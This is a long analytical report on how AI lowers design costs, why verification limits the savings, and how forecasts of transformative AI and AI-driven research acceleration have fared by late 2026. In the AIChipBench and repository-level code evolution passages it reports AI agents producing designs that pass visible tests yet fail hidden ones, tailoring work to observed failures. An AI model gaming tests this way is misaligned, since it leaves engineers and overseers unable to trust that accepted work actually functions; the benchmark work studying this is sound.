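If checking makes up 30% of a project's cost and gets no cheaper, a tenfold fall in the cost of design work achieves most of the possible saving, and another tenfold fall adds little. If verification takes half of a chip project's time and gets no faster, instant design would only halve the schedule.

The law assumes that the amount of checking stays the same, but cheaper computing can increase it by producing more candidates. Suppose 1 candidate in 100 is good, and an automatic test passes every good one and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 10 good ones and about 50 bad ones pass, so an expert must review six designs for each good one. Generating ten times as many candidates gives the expert ten times as many to review and leaves that ratio unchanged. Only a better test or a better source of candidates would improve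 the ratio.

Tests of AI-designed hardware suggest that bad designs often pass. In *AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), four coding agents made 9,136 attempts to design circuits that run small language models. The agents could use a set of public tests while they worked, and the researchers then applied hidden tests. In 148 cases, a design passed every public test but failed the hidden tests. The researchers later regraded 69 designs that had passed both sets, using new inputs and conditions, and 45 of them failed. The sample was small, so the failure rate for all accepted designs could differ. Still, a company that manufactured a chip because it had passed the original tests would have taken a serious risk.

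Someone also has to accept the risk that remains after review. According to *System Evaluation and Red-Teaming* (2026), a chapter of a Harvard textbook on using AI to design computers, lead architects are responsible for the technical recommendation, while a named person decides whether the design goes ahead and accepts that risk.

### How far AI can take over the checking

Amdahl's limit assumes that checking can't get cheaper. If AI cut the cost of checking from 30% of the original total to 15%, the limit would double, from 3.3 to 6.7. Near the limit, making checking cheaper would save far more than further cuts to design costs.

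*AIChipBench* provides the best measured example. A language model circuit stores intermediate results that it needs for later words. If it mistakenly stores one twice, the current word can still be correct, and the error appears several steps later. In a small circuit that Wang and colleagues built with this fault, the stored data was wrong from step 2, but the circuit did not choose a wrong word until step 6. An agent told only that the word is wrong has to guess where the fault began.

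The researchers therefore compared three kinds of automatic feedback. One reported wrong outputs, another also reported that the stored data were wrong somewhere, and the most detailed identified the first wrong value. Compared with feedback on outputs alone, the most detailed feedback raised the share of acceptable designs by 25 to 47 percentage points in all 12 combinations of agent and task. It also cut agent time per accepted design from 13.4 hours to 6.5.

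This feedback depended on a reference program that specified every output and every stored value at every step. With such a reference, a computer can detect and locate faults without an engineer. Writing one for a new kind of product is specification work, though, and any error in it will carry over into every design made to match it. The researchers also needed working circuits to show that the tasks were possible. People wrote some of these by hand, and for others an engineer reviewed, edited and assembled parts that an agent had drafted.

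In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of survey participants reported using AI or machine learning in verification beyond pilot projects, mainly to find the causes of failures, write tests and measure how much of a design the tests cover. The survey's definition of AI included older optimization methods, so this figure probably overstates the use of language models. Only 9.0% described AI as broadly integrated across their verification work. Participants named connecting AI to existing tools, data quality and trust as the main barriers. Cost was not among them, so cheaper computing would do little to speed adoption.

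Automated test writing is less reliable when the agent that writes the design can also see the tests. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026) warns that agents can tailor a circuit to the failures they observe without making it do what its users need. It recommends giving agents detailed feedback during repair and keeping separate tests for the final evaluation. *AIChipBench* takes this approach, and its regrading results suggest that even hidden tests have to cover far more than the development cases do.

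A formal proof avoids the gaps between tests by showing mathematically that a circuit has a stated property, such as never losing a message, for every possible input. AI that writes these proofs cheaply could remove a large amount of expert work. But somebody must still choose the properties, and a proof applies to a model of the circuit, which may leave out heat, power and software. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) notes that a finished product can fail even when every formal property holds, because of interactions between parts that different teams verified separately.

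Robotic laboratories could reduce the labor in physical tests, but they require a large initial investment. *Online Surrogate Repair* describes custom laboratory automation as costly and proposes running fewer experiments instead. Robots can prepare samples all night and run many tests in parallel, which suits small, cheap items such as chemical mixtures. They can't extend the 20 seconds of weightlessness available on an aircraft or make a propellant tank settle sooner.

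AI can lower the cost of finding faults, writing tests and proving stated properties. Some kernel developers, whose tests take seconds and whose mistakes are easy to correct, no longer read their agents' code. AI does much less to reduce the cost of measurements nobody has made yet, the length of physical tests, or the time a regulator takes to accept a new kind of evidence.

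## From cheaper design to forecasts of transformative AI

Forecasters need a further argument to get from the crossover to transformative AI, because cheap designs don't transform an economy by themselves. One argument is that computers might design AI itself. Evolution produced human intelligence by varying and selecting animals, so a large enough computer search might find intelligence too. The other argument is that if machines could design engines, drugs and factories far better and faster than people can, the result might rival the industrial revolution even if no machine had general intelligence.

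### The computation behind human intelligence

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) estimates what it would take to repeat the evolution of intelligence on computers. It counts neurons instead of animals, because testing an animal's intelligence plausibly requires simulating its brain while it develops and learns. Most of the neurons belong to small creatures. About 10^19 insects, each with a fruit fly's 10^5 neurons, have 10^24 in total, and the paper adds a factor of ten for all other animals. Before farming, all humans together had fewer than 10^18 neurons.

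The computation required depends on how closely the simulation follows each neuron. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP per second, and an electrically realistic one takes 1.2 million. More detailed models could take up to 10,000 times as much as the realistic one, while models that lump neurons together could take 1,000 times less than the simple one. Shulman and Bostrom calculated that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP per second, or about 10^38 to 10^51 FLOP in total.

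The upper end follows from their inputs, but the lower end looks about 1,000 times too low. Simulating 10^25 neurons at 1 FLOP per second each, a billion times faster than real time, takes 10^34 FLOP per second, or about 3 × 10^41 FLOP over a year.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reached nearly the same number in 2020. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes her derivation. She assumed that the average ancestor had the computing power of a nematode worm and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Together they would have performed about 10^25 FLOP per second for about 10^16 seconds, which gives 10^41 FLOP. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts this estimate at 10^45, which doesn't match Cotra's arithmetic.

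The table prices these amounts at the late-2026 rent of $2.74 per H100-hour, assuming that each chip runs at its peak of 10^15 FLOP per second. The last column gives the results of the break-even formula for a budget of $1 billion. The shorter time is the result if the price of computing halves every 1.7 years, and the longer one is the result if it halves every 2.5 years. For comparison, the first row shows one human brain at the 10^15 operations per second that Erdil and Besiroglu assumed.

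| Computation | FLOP | Cost in late 2026 | Years until it costs $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human brain over 30 years | 10^24 | $760,000 | already cheaper |
| Evolution, Shulman and Bostrom's lower end | 10^38 | $8 × 10^19 | 61 to 90 |
| Evolution, Cotra | 10^41 | $8 × 10^22 | 78 to 115 |
| Evolution, Shulman and Bostrom's upper end | 10^51 | $8 × 10^32 | 135 to 198 |

The computation in Cotra's estimate would cost about 700 million times the world's annual economic output. Shulman and Bostrom were similarly pessimistic about brute force. The fastest supercomputer of their day performed 10^16 FLOP per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that pace, even the lower end of their estimate was a century away.

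However, engineers would not have to copy evolution's inefficiencies. Much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites. Mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring, and evolution got stuck on designs that a person would have noticed and bypassed. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they had no good way to choose between these numbers. This range is too wide to predict when transformative AI will arrive: with a reduction of 5 orders of magnitude, Cotra's search would still cost $8 × 10^17, while with a reduction of 25, an H100 could finish it in ten seconds.

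Simulating evolution could also take more computing than estimated, because the estimates cover brains but leave out the bodies and surroundings that a simulation would need. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a search would need a realistic copy of nature, since a simpler environment full of reasoning problems might select for intelligence more efficiently.

Earth may also have been lucky. Anyone who asks how hard intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it did evolve, even if it almost never evolves elsewhere. If it evolves on only one planet in a million, repeating evolution would take a million runs on average, and a million times the computation of a single run. How much weight this possibility deserves depends on how to reason from one's own existence, which is unsettled. One common approach, the Self-Indication Assumption, gives more weight to worlds with many observers and therefore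 implies that intelligence evolves easily. For other approaches, Shulman and Bostrom looked at evidence such as abilities that evolved several times independently, and concluded that it rules out many, but not all, of the ways intelligence could be extremely hard to evolve.

### How Cotra turned computation into dates

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) used the evolution estimate as only one of several guesses, or anchors, for the computation needed to train transformative AI. Another was the computation a person's brain performs as they grow up. The most important anchors assumed a neural network about as powerful as a human brain and varied the length of the tasks it had to learn to plan for. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into one probability distribution, with a median of about 10^35 FLOP, assuming the methods of 2020.

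Epoch AI explains that the framework treats computation as the main bottleneck on AI progress. A training run becomes possible once

*S·f·a ≥ R*

where *S* is the most that any developer will spend on it, *f* is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, *a* is the efficiency of algorithms relative to 2020, and *R* is the computation required with 2020 methods. This resembles the break-even calculation for a design, except that the budget depends on what the richest developers will pay instead of what engineers cost. Cotra projected *S*, *f* and *a* forward and read off, for each year, the probability that *R* was within reach. Her median date was 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100.

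The product *S·f·a* is called effective computing. Cotra had expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but Astral Codex Ten reports that John Crox compared her forecast with data collected by Epoch AI and found 10.7-fold growth. In 2020, the language model GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train, 12 orders of magnitude less than Cotra's median. If effective computing grows by a constant factor *g* each year, closing that gap takes 12/log₁₀(*g*) years. That is 21.6 years at 3.6-fold growth, until about 2042, and 11.7 years at 10.7-fold growth, until about 2032. Cotra's own median date was later than 2042 because she expected growth in spending to slow down. Crox put the measured growth rates into a 2023 version of the model that also lets AI speed up AI research, and got 2030.

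Cotra was roughly right about spending and the price of computing. Most of the error came from her estimate of algorithmic progress, the component she admitted she had studied least. Her main source showed that the computation needed to match a well-known image classifier from 2012 had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, about 30% a year, because researchers can't optimize directly for a system that nobody has built. Instead, the efficiency of frontier AI tripled each year. Even the unadjusted 68% would have been too slow, giving a date of about 2038 in the simple calculation.

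The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist had warned that Cotra's elaborate model in effect depended on one or two inputs, and called the algorithm forecast a weak one. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, pointed out that she had used single values where she should have used ranges, which made the model overconfident. It gave transformative AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the dates that many forecasters now consider most likely.

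Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends a more modest use of the method, which is to set limits on the date. The evolution estimate suits this use best because it describes a very wasteful process that is known to have worked once. But 10^41 FLOP is not a strict upper limit, because evolution on Earth may have been lucky and the estimate leaves out the environment. The limit on how early the date could be turned out to be wrong.

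### A trillion times more computing

Kokotajlo (2021), in the LessWrong post *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, approached the question from the other end. Instead of asking how much computation transformative AI requires, he asked what people could build with a given amount. (An OOM is an order of magnitude.) In his thought experiment, computers become a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and networks to match, and researchers have until the end of 2020 to use them. A project that really took 10^23 FLOP can now use 10^35. He described five things they might build:

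- OmegaStar, a game-playing neural network as large as a human brain, trained on tens of thousands of games and on predicting text, images and video.
- Amp(GPT-7), an enormous language model that divides tasks among copies of itself and uses tools such as web search. An evolutionary search then improves the way the copies are organized.
- Crystal Nights, a repeat of evolution in a virtual world.
- Skunkworks, automated engineering based on far more detailed simulations.
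- Neuromorph, a set of simulated brains based on a scan, adjusted until one behaves intelligently.

Four of these aim at AI itself. Crystal Nights is the purest search. Even a trillionfold increase in compute would give it only 10^35 FLOP, while Cotra estimates that evolution used 10^41. The search would therefore have to be a million times more efficient than evolution, and Kokotajlo suggested ways to achieve this. Starting with large-brained land animals might save one or two orders of magnitude. The designers could also make big brains use little energy, raise the mutation rate, and fill the world with devices that dispense food to animals that solve puzzles. He compared this to dog breeding, which changed wolves much faster than natural selection had. These ideas are sensible, but he estimated the savings only for the first.

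He gave a 90% probability that at least one project would produce transformative AI, or 99% if he ignored other people's opinions and his own possible blind spots. Cotra's median of 10^35 FLOP corresponds to about 50%. He estimated that someone who answered 80% and otherwise accepted her model should expect transformative AI around 2040 instead of 2050.

### What Skunkworks would buy

The Skunkworks case tests whether automated engineering could be transformative through its effects. Kokotajlo started from NASA's evolved ST5 antenna and imagined applying the same method to products such as SpaceX's Raptor rocket engine. Each simulation would use a million times more computation, and the search would test 1,000 variants of a design in each of 1,000 generations. Multiplying these numbers gives the full factor of a trillion.

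The search is the cheaper half of Skunkworks. A million evaluations is about a thirtieth of the number in an average run by Koza's group in the 1990s. A detailed airflow simulation of a wing costs 30 cents to $1.50 today, so a million of them would cost $300,000 to $1.5 million, which an aircraft manufacturer can already afford. Companies with good simulators could therefore run the search now, and so far the results have been nothing like an industrial revolution.

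Using a million times more computation for each simulation would raise the cost to between $300 billion and $1.5 trillion. If the price of computing halves every 1.7 to 2.5 years, that cost will take 34 to 50 years to fall to today's cost of the basic search. In a typical airflow simulation, the extra computation would make the grid only about 32 times finer, because halving the grid spacing in all three directions produces eight times as many cells and requires time steps half as long, which takes 16 times the computation. The finer grid would capture much smaller eddies, but it wouldn't supply a missing measurement or a disturbance that nobody thought to include, such as the one that set off the propellant slosh on Falcon 1.

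Nostalgebraist objected more generally that the thought experiment's examples describe inputs and leave the reader to imagine the outcomes. Skunkworks amounts to the claim that more computing would be useful for engineering simulations, with no account of which engine or drug would result or what difference that would make. The same is true of Amp(GPT-7), whose search runs for 50,000 generations. Nostalgebraist calculated that the computation used to train GPT-3 could have supported a smaller version, with about 1,600 systems over 1,600 generations, and asked how anyone could tell whether either number was enough.

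Kokotajlo agreed that he had left out most of the argument. He said he had wanted to identify the disagreement that mattered most for timelines, and had hoped that critics would explain why particular designs would fail. He had also been reluctant to publish detailed plans for powerful AI. He said his argument was that existing systems had improved steadily as they grew, and that readers should extend those trends. He did not intend the size of the numbers to impress anyone, since a trillion "doesn't feel like anything" to him.

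That answer works much better for language models than for Skunkworks. Researchers had measured how a language model's accuracy improves with computation, over many orders of magnitude, but nobody had a similar curve relating the computation spent on engineering simulations to economic growth. Kokotajlo wrote that he wasn't sure Skunkworks would be a big deal. He suggested that it might help design nanomachines, or make it easier for small countries and other groups to build weapons of mass destruction. Either could be enormously important, but both depend on laboratories and factories as well as designs.

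The direct savings would not be transformative either. The world spends roughly 2% of its output on research and development. Even if including other design work doubled that figure, making all of it free would be a one-time saving of about 4% of output. Most of any transformative effect would have to come from products that nobody can design today, or from introducing new products much faster, and both are limited by the time needed for testing and manufacturing.

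Joe Carlsmith, who has written a report on the computing power of the brain, objected that people could have said the same thing in earlier eras. The IBM 704, the computer for which IBM wrote FORTRAN, allows a rough check. It performed about 12,000 floating-point operations per second, so a machine a trillion times as fast would match about 12 H100s. An enthusiast in 1957 could have listed impressive projects for such a machine, and people do run capable AI on 12 H100s today. But more computing alone would not have been enough in 1957, because today's AI programs depend on decades of later ideas and on text that people had not yet written or digitized.

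This is a good reason to distrust the feeling that a trillion must be enough. It is a weaker objection to the argument from trends, because by 2020, unlike in 1957, researchers had methods they knew improved with scale.

### A product of ten probabilities

In the most pessimistic of the well-known estimates, the cost of AI labor is a separate step. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) was an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. The paper lists ten events that would all have to happen by 2043 and estimates the probability of each, given that the earlier ones had happened.

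| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
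| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The third step, a crossover for labor in general, has the lowest probability in the table. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second, and they gave an 80% chance that AGI would need an amount within four orders of magnitude of that. They also estimated that computer hardware was about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than brains, and expected it to improve by no more than about two. Even with that improvement, AGI would have to use about 1,000 times less computation than a brain to meet the $25 limit. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the probability of this is 17%, close to their 16%.

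The result depends almost entirely on the estimate for the brain. Using Erdil and Besiroglu's 10^15 operations per second raises the probability from 17% to 79%. Changing the wage to $102 an hour, the cost of a mechanical engineer, raises it only to 22%.

Existing agents suggest that skilled work can take much less computation than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected. Hsu's agent cost $3.82 per hour to run while designing its processors, enough to rent about 1.4 H100s. Unless the developer was selling tokens at a loss, the agent used at most about 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly 200,000 times less than the middle of their range for the brain. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because designing a textbook processor is a narrow task and AGI in their sense must be able to do nearly every job. But if engineering work needed around 10^20 FLOP per second, no agent could have designed a processor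 for $10. Their 16% estimate now looks much too low, at least for work done on a computer.

Hardware has also improved somewhat faster than they expected. Epoch AI measured 49% annual growth in performance per dollar. If that rate continued for 15 years, performance per dollar would grow by a factor of about 400, or 2.6 orders of magnitude.

Correcting the cost step alone leaves the forecast low. Setting its probability to 100% raises the product to only 2.5%. Setting all of the first three steps to 100% raises it to 10.4%, because the other seven steps still have to succeed.

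Multiplying the probabilities is valid as long as each is conditional on the success of the steps before it. But the steps tend to succeed or fail together, and people find it hard to account for this fully. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be easy, giving each of ten steps a 95% chance of success, or hard, giving each a 20% chance. Considered alone, each step has a 57.5% chance, and multiplying ten of these gives 0.4%, the same as in the table. The true probability that all ten succeed is 30%, because every step is very likely to succeed if progress is easy.

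Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection. They acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds" and said they had adjusted each one for the success of the others. For example, they assumed that in a world close to AGI, chip factories would expand much faster, but regulation and war would also become more likely, which lowers the product. The directions of these adjustments are reasonable, but nobody can check whether they are large enough. A forecaster who had seen AI invented, taught quickly and run cheaply should be much more confident about robots and factories, since such AI could help design them.

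The list also sets a higher standard than transformative AI needs to meet. A system that designed far better power plants and medicines might transform the economy even if robots could not do most physical jobs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said they were not estimating the probability of such partial automation, so their 0.4% estimate has little bearing on whether automated engineering could have transformative effects.

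### The forecasts in December 2026

Most of these forecasts are for dates still in the future, but shorter-term forecasts have tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The forecasters included AI experts, the public, and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events.

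| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
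| AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts on the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. One of his explanations for the underestimates is that forecasters expected a 2024 speedup to fade, and it didn't.

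The boldest detailed scenario, *AI 2027*, was only somewhat too fast, and its error was smaller than that of most other forecasts, which were too slow. The scenario, which Kokotajlo helped to write, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later revised this to about 75%.

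Todd and most other forecasters expected no large changes in GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. AI has advanced much faster than expected without yet transforming the economy. This record supports earlier dates for what AI can do, but gives much less support to the assumption that economic transformation follows immediately. Many of the measures of AI progress are tests that a computer can mark, and AI may improve more slowly at design work that requires physical experiments.

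Kokotajlo told nostalgebraist that he could have made much the same point in his thought experiment with a factor of a million. At 10.7-fold growth a year, effective computing increased by a factor of about 1.5 million between 2020 and 2026. Better algorithms accounted for several hundredfold of that, so this is not a clean test of what more computing could do with the ideas of 2020. Still, of the projects in the thought experiment, the closest to what happened is Amp(GPT-7), a language model that uses tools and divides up its work. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo identifies the "bureaucracies" of language models that he predicted in 2021 with what developers now call agent scaffolding. Crystal Nights and Neuromorph have no comparable counterparts, and engineering simulations alone have not produced the effects imagined for Skunkworks.

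Cotra also revised her forecast, moving her median to 2040 by 2022. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that a naive extrapolation of the speedup at one leading developer implies superintelligence within a year.

### Human data instead of blind search

Today's AI was developed by training on human writing, not by blind search. A book excerpt in Fortune (2026) describes how language models start with nothing like a dictionary and become skilled with language by learning to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, quoted there, said that such a system ends up with "lots of linguistic knowledge, but it wasn't put in by people." The system learned that knowledge from text people had written, without programmers entering it.

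Training therefore takes far less computation than evolution did. Natural selection gets very little information from an animal's whole life, mainly how many offspring it left. A language model in training gets a correction after every token, and a gradient gives the adjustment for each of its billions of parameters. The training text also contains the results of an earlier search, since human brains and culture produced it. If the computation in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP, it reached about 10^27 FLOP in 2026, 14 orders of magnitude less than Cotra's estimate for evolution. Shulman and Bostrom had wondered whether cleverer methods would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

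Developers do add something like a search afterward, using reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind AlphaChip. Todd lists reinforcement learning among the four drivers of recent progress, along with training on text, longer reasoning and agent scaffolding. It has taken AI beyond the text it learned from, most clearly in mathematics, where AI has solved hundreds of problems that people had not. But the search is practical only because it starts from sensible attempts, as it does in circuit design.

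The argument that cheap search would lead to AI was therefore roughly right in its conclusion but wrong in its reasoning. More computing did bring much more capable AI, but nobody had to repeat evolution, and the price of 10^41 FLOP is almost no help in forecasting the date of transformative AI. Kokotajlo had written that his optimism could prove wrong mainly if AI needed a massive blind search, and so far it has not needed one.

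Events also happened in a different order than early work on automated design suggested. Koza and Pollack expected cheaper computing to make design cheap in one field after another, using search programs that knew nothing about engineering. Instead, AI trained on human writing became generally capable first, which made design by AI agents cheap. A fall in the cost of designing processors or chemical plants is now better evidence of how capable AI has become than of how soon a search program will discover capable AI.

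Training on human data also affects which designs become cheap. In fields where knowledge is unwritten or measurements have not been made, an agent has less to learn from and must rely on simulation and experiment. Forecasts of an industrial transformation depend heavily on those fields, and neither token prices nor mathematics test scores show how quickly design in them will become cheap.

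## When machines design chips and AI systems

Automated design runs on chips and AI software, so a cheaper way to design either one also makes later designs cheaper, which a cheaper way to design bridges does not. A crossover in these two fields could therefore bring about crossovers in other fields sooner.

### How the loop works

If AI agents become cheaper than engineers at improving AI software, developers order more of this work, and some of it produces a better training method or a faster kernel. The same chips can then run more agents, or more capable ones, so an hour of agent work costs less and developers order more again. The same loop applies when agents design chips, except that a factory has to make the chips before anyone benefits.

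Under the break-even rule, cheaper computing and more efficient AI both raise the cutoff for a task, so machines take over more tasks, including some chip and AI design.

Diminishing returns work against the loop. Researchers tend to make the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work.

### A growth model with one parameter

A simple model shows which effect wins. Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software and *E* all the research done on it so far, both set to 1 at the start. Let *r* be the number of times *S* doubles when *E* doubles once, so that *S = E^r*. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. Research then accumulates at a rate proportional to *S*:

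*dE/dt = c·S = c·E^r*

where *c* is a constant. Solving this shows that each doubling of *S* takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings (32-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 15.5 years |
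| 1 | The same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2.0 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 1.4 years |

Efficiency has recently doubled roughly every six months, according to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). That figure is midway between the eight months it takes for the efficiency of training language models to double and the roughly four months it takes for the cost of running them to halve. Full automation would probably shorten the first doubling too, since companies could run far more AI researchers than they can hire human ones. In the model, any *r* above 1 makes efficiency infinite within a finite time, so the model can only describe the early part of an acceleration.

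Researchers usually estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If efficiency doubles twice a year while inputs double once, *r* is 2. Forethought used the number of human researchers as the input and found that efficiency had probably grown faster than that number, so *r* was probably above 1. It concluded that AI research could accelerate on fixed hardware, a scenario it calls a software intelligence explosion.

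This method can overestimate *r*, because some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to illustrate this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with the old algorithms would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. But at 10^25 FLOP the new algorithms would have been only 2.5 times as efficient, which is the relevant figure when hardware is fixed.

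Davidson considers the effect small, but in his example it reduces the growth rate of efficiency, and therefore *r*, by about a quarter. That would lower an estimate of 2 to 1.5, which still implies acceleration, but it would lower an estimate of 1.2 to 0.9, which doesn't.

### AlphaEvolve's savings

Google has measured the computing saved by AlphaEvolve, an automated design system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to programs and evolutionary search to keep the best ones. It found a better rule for assigning jobs to the machines in Google's data centers, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. It also made a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their training time by 1%. In chip design, it removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google adopted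 the change for an upcoming AI chip.

These gains show that the loop exists, but they are small. Even if the 0.7% and 1% gains both applied to all of Google's computing, and AlphaEvolve produced the same gains every year, efficiency would take 41 years to double. By comparison, chip performance per dollar has recently grown by 49% a year.

Small gains can still be profitable because a company applies them to every machine it owns. For a company that spends $10 billion a year on computing, a 0.7% gain is worth $70 million a year, enough to employ about 250 hardware engineers at the full cost calculated earlier. Automated design can therefore pay for itself in this field long before it can do most of the design work. Google also reported that AlphaEvolve saved labor by reducing kernel optimization from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

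Agents may run out of easy savings in heavily optimized systems. After their trials with chip design software, Zhu and colleagues expect agents to improve neglected details sooner than they improve whole tools that experts have refined for years. In one trial, agents made a program faster by having it evaluate several possible circuit changes together, but the advantage shrank when the researchers compared the program with stronger alternatives. Neural architecture search, AlphaChip and Design Conductor also automate parts of the loop, but none has been shown to keep it going without people.

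### Jalapeño and the wait for factories

OpenAI's Jalapeño, an AI chip it designed with Broadcom, reportedly reached tape-out in nine months. Verkor puts the usual time for the most complex chips at 18 to 36 months. On a company podcast in October 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said its models had helped reduce the area of circuits in the chip it was developing with Broadcom. He said human experts could have found the same improvements, but would have needed another month to reach some that were far down their lists.

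That is useful help, but it doesn't show how much of the short schedule was due to AI. Broadcom has experienced designers and existing circuit blocks, and reuse was the largest source of productivity gains in the chip industry's own figures. The nine months may also leave out earlier work. On the same podcast, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the companies had been designing a custom chip for about 18 months, though he may not have meant Jalapeño.

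After tape-out, a factory still has to make the chips, and running them takes memory, servers, buildings and power. Suppose a new generation takes 24 months to design and 12 to manufacture and install. Cutting the design time to nine months shortens the cycle from 36 months to 21, which makes it 1.7 times as fast. Even instant design would leave the 12 months of manufacturing and installation, making the cycle only three times as fast.

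Chip research has had high returns. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping chip density doubling on schedule took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Density grew far more than 18-fold over the same period, so their estimate implies an *r* of about 5. The hardware loop could therefore be powerful over decades, even though each cycle takes years.

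The software loop doesn't depend on manufacturing. Google could install AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule on machines it already owned. A new training method takes longer to produce benefits, because large training runs last months, but it can still be improved several times before a new chip reaches a data center. If a sudden acceleration happens, it will probably start in software.

### What OpenAI's loss data show

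Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is lower when it gives more probability to the text that actually comes next. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's measurements in the post *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued that developers should use loss as a shared basis for safety standards.

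In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line with one bend to the log-perplexity of 13 models on code from OpenAI that the models had not seen in training. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At those rates, it fell nearly twice as much in the nine months after the bend as in the three years before it.

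The fit uses only dates and losses, so it can't show how much of the acceleration came from AI. AI may have contributed, since agents were doing more of the developers' work by 2026, but the pseudonymous gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once. Brockman had described the model that appeared around the time of the bend in similar terms.

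The earlier data fit this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. That stall makes the later drop look faster. Averaged over the four years, loss fell by about 0.05 a year, so the recent pace is about three times the average, not seven. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the data may not correct for a change in how the models divide text into tokens.

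Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. OpenAI's loss has also bent without a matching bend in two broad measures of capability, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

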